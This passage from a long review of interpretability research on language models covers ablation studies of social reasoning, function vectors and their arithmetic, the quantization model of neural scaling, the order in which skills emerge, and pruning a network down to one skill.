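Scoring answers by letter could hide a real effect in the study by Jamaa and colleagues. Wong and colleagues found that models select an option before they select its letter. If zeroing 1% of units disrupts the letter, accuracy falls even when the model has understood the story, and it might fall by a similar amount whichever units are zeroed. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answers' own words. They also tested each model only on questions it had answered better than chance before the ablation, since a model already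 guessing has little accuracy to lose.

Neither study varied all these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The findings are also closer than they first appear, because five of the eight localisers that Tsvilodub and colleagues tried did no reliable extra damage to either ability, much as Jamaa and colleagues found.

### Grammar apart from social reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence from functional competence. It defines formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network. Functional competence covers what people do with language, including reasoning and recalling facts. Irony and theory of mind both belong to functional competence.

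Hanna and colleagues compared five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with functional tasks, such as recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. Two formal circuits typically shared 15% of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by a formal and a functional circuit. By this measure, the models had no single grammar network that the formal tasks shared.

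Hanna and colleagues also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. On their scale, 0 means no better than a model given a misleading input, and 1 means as well as the full model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. All these scores are low, but they separate formal from functional tasks better than the overlap between circuits does. A few shared connections may matter more than many unimportant ones, so counting shared connections is a poor way to decide whether two abilities share a mechanism. The study left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it.

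Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks, nine of them social. Instead of a localiser, they used pairs of almost identical questions. In one pair, Ali either praises or shames Wei in front of the class, and the model has to say how Wei feels. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the second task's alternative question.

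| Neurons chosen for | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The language neurons were by far the most selective. They may have affected other language tasks partly because some of the tasks are near-duplicates. Three of the eight test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "those". But this overlap would not explain why tasks of other kinds were almost unaffected.

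The social neurons showed the same pattern more weakly, and the difference was not statistically significant on its own. The nine tasks cover topics such as emotions, beliefs, moral judgements and who is whose boss, but none involves irony. Neurons that mattered for one task often mattered little for another, so social reasoning may itself consist of several skills.

### One shared skill or a failure to separate two

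If zeroing the same units lowers a model's performance on both theory-of-mind and pragmatics tasks, both kinds of task may use one reusable skill, such as representing what somebody believes. It is also possible that the method failed to separate two different skills, or that it damaged something many tasks need.

Patching could help distinguish these possibilities. In a second version of the traffic story, Luca has not seen the GPS and thinks the road is about to clear, so "Great, we'll be early" is sincere. The traffic is the same, and only his belief differs. If patching a few units from the second version into the original made the model treat the remark as sincere, those units would carry information about Luca's belief. If patching the same units between false-belief stories also changed the model's prediction of where Tom would look for his keys, the two abilities would share a representation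 of belief.

The existing ablations suggest that the shared skill may have little to do with minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of their models on analogies and on tracking the contents of boxes. Zeroing the units from the latent-belief and game localisers harmed box tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Box tracking doesn't require reasoning about beliefs, but a model must keep track of where things are to say where Tom last saw his keys, and of the delay to recognise Luca's irony. Keeping track of a described situation could therefore be a reusable skill that both abilities rely on, even though the localisers were designed to find something else.

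The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, which makes it less likely that the ablations damaged all reasoning. But general damage could still explain the results, because there is no reliable evidence that pragmatics suffered more than grammar and entailment.

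## Vectors that carry a task and can be added together

The experiments on irony and false beliefs switched parts of a model off, but researchers can also switch a skill on. Given the text "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model will probably continue with "small". The text never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a vector, which they called a function vector, that makes a model give opposites even without the example pairs.

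### Extracting the vector

For each task, Todd and colleagues wrote prompts with ten example pairs and a final query, and kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. Let a_j(p) be the output of attention head j at the last token of prompt p. They first averaged this output over the prompts for a task t:

ā_j(t) = average of a_j(p) over the prompts p for task t.

The average keeps what the prompts have in common and blurs the particular words.

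They then shuffled the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might stand next to "short" and the pairs no longer revealed the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt p̃, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, a form of activation patching. The head's causal indirect effect is the probability that the right answer y regains:

CIE_j(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with head j's output set to ā_j(t)) − P(y | p̃).

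If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer after the shuffled prompt from 4% to 9%, the effect is 0.05. The strongest head in GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights, had about this effect on average across tasks.

Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's 448 heads by their average effect over 18 tasks and kept the top ten. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

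v(t) = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the ten heads.

The ten heads are the same for every task, but their outputs differ. To use the vector, the researchers added it to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect using the whole activation at one layer. Their term "task vector" can also mean the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers add these weight differences together too, and *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measures how the result depends on the prompts. Adding weight differences changes the model itself, as grafting does, while adding a function vector affects only one run.

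### Starting a task without examples

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
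| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Results varied by task. With the vector and no examples, GPT-J reached 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses. The choice of heads mattered, since adding a whole layer's average activation instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

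The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Given the capital-city vector, it completed "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam" instead of mentioning tulips and windmills.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues tested whether vectors for simple tasks could produce a vector for a combined one. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Three tasks have their own example prompts: copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). The fourth task is to give the capital of the last item (Paris), and its vector comes from arithmetic:

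v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy).

This would work perfectly if each vector were the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. Write these parts as p and q. The right-hand side is then

(p_first + q_capital) + (p_last + q_copy) − (p_first + q_copy) = p_last + q_capital.

The table compares models given ten examples of the combined task, a vector extracted from such examples, or the vector built by arithmetic. The models received no examples in the two vector conditions.

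| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: arithmetic | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
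| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| First letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

In Llama 2 70B, arithmetic did at least as well as the extracted vector on all eight tasks, and in GPT-J on seven, so the arithmetic does not explain most of the low scores. Llama 2 70B could translate the last item when given examples, but neither vector made it do so reliably. But in Llama 2 13B, arithmetic did worse than the extracted vector on three tasks, including capital cities, where its accuracy was 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted vector.

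Vector arithmetic nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy at naming the capital of the last country in a list, compared with giving it ten examples. The model could evidently do the task more often than it did when it had to infer the task from examples. Perhaps the examples didn't make clear which item in the list to use.

However, all eight combinations use the same difference, v(last, copy) − v(first, copy), so the experiment tests only one change of position, from first to last, with eight operations. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on complementary mechanisms, which would make them unusually easy to combine. The experiment doesn't show that adding an antonym vector to a French vector would make a model output the French word for "small" when given "big".

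The results are also weak evidence of compositional generalisation. The arithmetic used no examples of the combined tasks, but the models could already perform most of those tasks when given examples, and the tasks may have appeared in their training data.

### Whether the model needs these heads

Adding a vector can make a model perform a task even if the model normally relies on a different mechanism. The main rival explanation of in-context learning was induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head at the next "Mrs" attends to "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads.

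Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, so removing one kind could easily remove some of the other's function.

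Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of one kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still substantially lowered accuracy on tasks the researchers had not used to identify those heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind did about the same damage.

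Earlier studies had favoured induction heads partly because they used a different measure. They tested how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which induction heads affected more than function-vector heads did. The two kinds of head seem to be related, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happened.

The same small set of heads thus matters for many tasks, whereas Li and Li chose heads that serve one visual skill and not others. Removing the set would harm performance on both antonyms and plurals, so any separation between those tasks lies in what the heads output rather than in which heads are active.

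Adding up a few heads with equal weights is also a crude summary of that output. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned a separate weight for every head. They also tested small models that other researchers had trained to infer numerical functions from examples. In these models, function vectors with equal weights failed to preserve the function on prompts longer than those in training, while the learned weights did better.

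### How examples form the vector

A function vector averages over many prompts, but a model has to work out the task from the one prompt in front of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example in a prompt contributes. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query, and extracted a vector v_i for each example i. They then fitted the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum:

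v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n.

The weights depended on an example's position in the prompt and were the same for every prompt in a batch. In the main model, Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual vectors. Adding the sums to prompts without examples recovered most of the actual vectors' effect.

Some examples fit more than one task. If the task is to capitalise the first letter, "Paris: Paris" could equally be an example of copying, while "river: River" could not. With ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads mostly gave more weight to recent examples. When two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This effect was stronger when the examples could attend to earlier examples, so the examples do not contribute entirely independently.

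Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt, which would limit what the vector can express. Given one example with input x₁ and output y₁, a simplified transformer estimates the task as the matrix W = y₁x₁ᵀ, up to a constant. This matrix maps every input to a multiple of y₁.

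Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, so W must turn a into A and A into a. Both outputs lie on the same line, so A = ca for some number c. Applying W to A gives a = WA = cWa = cA = c²a, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap the two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama 7B. With ten examples, the model was always right at changing lower-case letters to upper case, changing upper to lower, and switching a letter of either case to the other. With the task vector, it scored 91% and 99% on the one-way tasks but only 55% on switching, where it could produce the right letter but failed to choose the right case. Vectors for translating in both directions and for switching between verb forms also did worse than examples, though examples often worked less well on those tasks than on changing case.

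The antonym vector was an exception, scoring 73% compared with 83% for examples. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating opposite words as opposite vectors, which is doubtful because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same rule in both directions, while switching case requires the model to check the input and choose between two rules. Adding the vectors for "upper case" and "lower case" would not provide a way to choose between them.

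### Changing the wording and the question format

Todd and colleagues tried their vectors on 20 other prompt layouts. With a vector and no examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40.0%, lower than with the original layout but far above the 6.2% it reached without a vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger test with 12 tasks, eight wordings of each and six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Its vectors were differences between average activations with and without examples, rather than sums of selected heads. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors scored 73.8% with the wording they came from and 74.4% with others. Spanish translation dropped most, from 83.3% to 65.6%. But every wording named or described the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the prompt already contained part of the information the vector was meant to supply.

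Opiełka and colleagues tested a larger change, from open questions to multiple choice. They extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and cause, from English pairs, pairs in another language and English multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90.

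Opiełka and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the prompts' format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads hardly overlapped with the function-vector heads, and the top 20 of each kind had at most four heads in common in any model.

To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English-French translations. For "salty", the model gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got only 2%. The table shows which output gained most when they added an antonym vector.

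| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French pairs | "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector evidently encodes the form of the answer as well as the relation. The concept vector is more consistent, but it had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so it can only strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests.

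Like the directions for different metaphors, the near-perpendicular function vectors could still share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and that all the different parts are perpendicular to one another. The vectors for two tasks in the same format then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, while those for the same task in two formats have a cosine of 1/10 = 0.10, even though their task parts are identical. Nadaf also found that, once the task was known, the cosine between two vectors was almost no help in predicting whether one would work in place of the other.

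The arithmetic that Todd and colleagues used for lists could test this. A researcher could take the antonym vector from multiple-choice questions, subtract the synonym vector from the same format, and add the synonym vector from open questions. If the task part is the same in both formats, the resulting vector should make the model produce antonyms in open questions.

### Containing a skill or selecting it

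The same vector makes a model answer "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so the knowledge that distinguishes the answers must come from the rest of the network. The vector might still produce the answers by shifting every country's representation towards that of its capital, as in word-vector arithmetic, where adding a fixed difference to a country's vector leads to its capital.

Antonyms show that function vectors don't generally work by adding a fixed shift from the input word to the answer. If adding v turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" into "big", so 2v = 0 and the vector would do nothing. A similar argument applies to the vector Todd and colleagues extracted for the next item in a sequence, with which GPT-J continued from Sunday to Monday and from "z" to "a", because these sequences loop back to their start. Function vectors also had almost no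 effect when added in the last layers, where a direct shift towards the answer should still work, so later layers apparently have to carry out the task.

Function vectors contain some information about the answers. Todd and colleagues converted them into scores for words, and the capital-city vector favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words by the same amounts as the originals. The capital-city substitute reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, while the antonym substitute reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. The favoured words therefore account for part of the effect on some tasks and almost none on others.

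Nadaf reports stronger evidence. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B name the right capital up to 88% of the time, yet when Nadaf decoded the model's layers, the answer was among the ten most likely next words in at most 5.6% of cases without steering and 7.8% with it. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, however. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the decoding looked only at the first. Decoding the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, so the steered model must usually have written something else before the answer, or written the answer in a form that the decoding did not count.

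Nam and colleagues separated working out a task from carrying it out. They multiplied each head's output in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by a learned number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers on five of the six tasks in the accuracy table above, so that the model failed when it had to infer a task from ten examples but succeeded when given a written instruction. They then tested the sixth task, and repeated this with each task left out in turn.

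Accuracy with examples fell to zero on the task left out, but with instructions the model could still name capitals, translate into French and form past tenses. Training the numbers for the opposite result made the model fail with instructions, but with examples it could still capitalise, translate into French, and form past tenses and plurals. French and past tenses therefore show a double dissociation between inferring a task from examples and following an instruction. The computation for forming past tenses must lie at least partly outside the heads that either intervention suppressed.

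A function vector therefore seems to select a computation that the model already has. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, which can be used to call the function but doesn't contain its code. Adding two vectors combines two such references, but the network must still be able to carry out both operations together.

The separation is incomplete for some tasks. When Nam and colleagues suppressed learning from examples, the model's accuracy at forming plurals from written instructions fell from 98% to 21%. Some of the heads that help the model recognise a task from examples may also help it produce the answer.

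## Skills as discrete units acquired during training

A function vector can only select a computation that the model acquired during training, so some researchers look for skills in the record of how a network learned. If a network acquires each skill all at once, that record could reveal separate units that are hard to find in the finished network.

Researchers track training through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. The loss on one token is −log of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing. As models grow or see more text, the average loss falls smoothly and roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Particular abilities, however, can appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single explanation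 for both observations.

### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that predicting text requires many separate computations, which it calls quanta. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most useful quanta first. A larger model, or one trained for longer, acquires more of them. A quantum can also be the retrieval of a single fact, so the term is broader than "skill".

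Let p_k be the share of tokens whose prediction needs the k-th quantum, and suppose that these shares follow a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose also that each token needs only one quantum, and that its loss is b before the network acquires that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has the average loss

L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is close to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α / α. Therefore

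L(n) − a ∝ n^−α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number of quanta, n, is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models with public training records. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes more than 4,000 times as many quanta.

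A similar argument applies to the amount of data. If a network must see τ examples of a quantum to acquire it, then D training examples are enough for every quantum with D·p_k ≥ τ. That gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), so the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The derivation shows that jumps could produce the smooth curve, but so could a process that is smooth throughout. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

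### A test with known skills

To study the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of skills they had defined themselves. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. In sparse parity, a network receives a long string and must output the parity of a few particular bits, but it is not given their positions. Michaud and colleagues combined 500 such tasks. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on to indicate the task, followed by 100 random bits. The answer to each task was the parity of its own set of three random bits, so if those bits were 1, 0 and 1, the answer was 0. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law with α = 0.4.

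When small networks with one hidden layer were trained on 500 tasks, the loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply, roughly in order from the most common task to the rarest. The average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly as a power law. But not all the exponents matched the theory. For the number of training steps, the predicted exponent was about 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45, because rare tasks took less extra time than expected.

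Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out where the abruptness could come from. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two weights, one for each layer of a small network. Each weight grows faster as the other grows, so the strength R_k of skill k, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows an S-shaped curve:

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + c·e^(−r·p_k·t)),

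where t is training time and c and r are constants. After fitting one constant to a network that learned a single skill, they could predict roughly when each of five skills would emerge in a real network. On this account, a network acquires a skill quickly but not instantaneously. The real networks also took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, because several hidden neurons contributed to it and learned at different speeds.

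Both studies used data built from independent tasks, so they show what happens if the data have that structure, but not whether ordinary text has it.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Nobody has a list of the skills, or quanta, of English, so Michaud and colleagues looked for a way to find them without naming them first. For each prediction, the gradient of the loss measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. If a model uses the same weights in the same way for two predictions, the two gradients should point in similar directions.

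Michaud and colleagues applied this method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that handle its vocabulary. They took 10,000 tokens to which the model had given a probability of more than 90%, excluding any it could have copied from earlier in the text. They computed the gradient for each token and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into 400 groups with similar gradients. They also ran the method on a model trained on simple children's stories.

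| Model | What the predictions in a group have in common |
|---|---|
| Pythia | The next number in a numbered sequence |
| Children's stories | "time" after "Once upon a" |
| Children's stories | A comma after an expression of time, such as "All of a sudden" |
| Children's stories | The quotation mark that opens a character's reply |
| Children's stories | A noun that the story has already mentioned, such as "door" or "wagon" |

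Many but not all of the groups made sense. In most of them, the model predicted the same token every time, which could by itself make the gradients similar. Michaud and colleagues inspected these groups and found that the token usually followed for a consistent reason. The number group is better evidence because its predictions are different tokens that follow from one rule.

Gradient clustering puts each prediction into exactly one group, so it assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and they consider the assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than only once. This would happen if several quanta contributed to each prediction. For instance, when GPT-4 wrote "dance with steel", its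 choice of "steel" presumably depended on grammar, the topic of duelling and the metaphor, but gradient clustering would have to assign the word to one group.

If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which is within the margin of error of at least 0.2. But the same method gave about −1.1 on the sparse-parity tasks, where the true slope was −1.4, so it is too inaccurate to provide strong support for the theory.

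### Gains hidden in the loss

If one prediction depends on several skills, its loss curve mixes their separate gains. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each curve into parts. Suppose that the weights move by Δθ between two moments in training, and let b be a direction in the space of weights, with length 1. The movement along b changes the loss on token x by about

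(∇L(x)·b)(Δθ·b),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient for that token. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training, followed each token's loss along each direction, and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes. They clustered each direction separately, so one token could belong to several groups.

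They first tested the method on a model with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves grouped the digits of the answers by position but did not separate out those that require carrying a 1.

| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a jump after the ordinary loss had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
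| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction | 97% | 36% |

Using the highest share favors methods that produce many groups, since one group may be nearly pure by chance. But the second of the 50 directions already gave a group that was 90% carries, so the result doesn't depend on searching through all 50.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for phrases that rename a noun moved in the opposite way to the loss for similar-looking phrases in lists, which suggests that learning one pattern temporarily hurt the other. The researchers chose the final descriptions by hand after looking at typical examples.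 The method needs many copies of a model saved during training, and they have used it only on small models.

### The order in which skills emerge

If quanta have a natural order, different models should acquire the same skills in a similar sequence. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "running" is a simple task, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" is a composite task that adds capitalisation. They counted a task as having emerged when a model first reached 80% accuracy on it.

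Every pair of models acquired the skills in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation. Several of the models were trained on very different mixtures of text and code, so the common order does not simply reflect a common training set.

The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with the point at which a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53. They note that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. But with the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place, so models could agree partly because the same tasks were too hard for all of them.

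In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involved finding a first letter, and the design of the tests may explain them. The simple version gives the model a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite version gives it a single word, so finding the first letter may have been harder on its own than as part of the composite task.

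Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a composite task over training, using only the learning curves of tasks with similar function vectors. The predictions were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when those tasks could include other composites, and by 19 to 32 points when they could include only simple tasks. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps the need to apply one operation to the result of another.

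### Demand, difficulty and shortcuts

Usefulness alone can't determine the order, because some computations are easy only for a network that already has others. Learning to calculate x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a study from the AI company Sakana AI, added this to the theory. The time T that a network needs to acquire a quantum is roughly

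T ∝ κ / p,

where p is the demand, or the share of examples that need the quantum, and κ is how hard it is to acquire given what the network can already do. Demand matters because each training step averages the gradients of many examples. A computation that 10% of the examples need receives ten times the push of one that 1% need.

Minniti and colleagues tested how the two factors compete in a new version of sparse parity, in which some tasks build on others. The answer to a "child" task was the NAND of the answer to its "parent" task and the parity of two further bits, where NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. They varied only how often child tasks appeared relative to parent tasks.

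| Frequency of child tasks relative to parent tasks | Cases in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When parent and child tasks were nearly equally common, the networks always learned the parent first and could then have built on it. When child tasks were five times as common, the networks usually found a shortcut to the child's answer. The way networks learn the same set of skills can therefore depend on the data.

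Learning the parent first doesn't prove that a network reuses the parent's computation. In a separate experiment with more levels, Minniti and colleagues found that each level added only about 14% to the learning time after they accounted for frequency. They interpret this as depth slightly slowing learning, not as evidence that the parent was a strict prerequisite or that the network reused it internally.

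Their work also shows how a prediction can depend on two quanta and still improve in steps. Suppose an answer is the NAND of two random bits, and each bit is itself a parity that the network has to learn. Once the network has learned one parity, it can predict the answer with certainty when that bit is 0, because the NAND is then always 1. When the bit is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. Each case occurs half the time, which makes the average loss half a bit. In one training run, the loss on such a task stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the second parity. With many more quanta per prediction, the steps would become too small to distinguish from gradual improvement.

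Minniti and colleagues then studied a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to write numbers such as 346 in words. They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its training record. When they used a finer breakdown into 22 parts, the rarer parts tended to appear later in training, as the theory predicts. They also built a smaller model from the 13 candidates, and it matched the original on 84.7% of its word-by-word predictions.

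A description that treated each quantum as either needed or not needed accounted for 45 to 53% of the variation in how much each prediction gained from training, depending on the layer. An unrestricted description with the same number of parts accounted for 75 to 79%. Discrete units were therefore only an approximation, even in a task with a few clear rules. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on natural language or on large language models.

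### Learning a combination through its parts

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows how much a network can depend on learning the parts of a skill. The researchers gave networks 64 random bits and four component tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different set of four bits. In the composite task, all four control bits were on and the network had to compute the parity of all 16 bits from the component tasks.

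Of 40 networks trained on the four components and the composite together, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within two billion.

The number of possible combinations helps explain why. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned to compute the four component parities only has to take the parity of the four results. If those are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the parity of all 16 bits is 1.

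A network with two hidden layers could compute the component parities in the first and combine them in the second. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite when they trained on its components, though more slowly. These networks had no second hidden layer in which to combine the parities, so the components must also help in some other way. The task is also artificial, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark note that many real tasks don't require such broad training.

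### Pruning a network down to one skill

In the 2025 paper, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then asked whether skills that a network learns as units also have their own neurons. If they did, a researcher could keep one skill and discard the rest by pruning (permanently removing parts of the network). They trained networks on two composite tasks, A and B, each with three components of its own. The tasks used different bits, so neither needed information from the other.

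They scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on A,

s = |loss on A without the neuron − loss on A with it|,

and removed the neurons with the lowest scores first. They then trained the pruned network on A for another 1,000 steps. That is too short to learn A from nothing, so if accuracy recovered, part of the original mechanism must have survived.

In many networks, pruning for task A did not eliminate the ability to do task B. Even after researchers removed as many neurons as they could without losing A, a little further training often restored some of the ability to do B. Some neurons had high scores for both tasks. The outcome varied with the network's size and random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for A eliminated B. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping the two skills separate, so whether they separate may be largely a matter of luck.

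They could improve the separation by training the network further on A with a penalty added to the loss:

λ Σ ‖θ_g‖, summed over all neurons g,

where θ_g is the list of all the weights into and out of neuron g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, called group lasso, favours solutions in which whole neurons shrink to nothing. Afterwards, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark could prune more neurons without losing A, and they could no longer recover B at any level of pruning. But this further training used only examples of A. It reorganised the network around A and erased B, so it doesn't show that the two skills were separate beforehand, or that one network could hold both in separate neurons.

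### Pruning a language model

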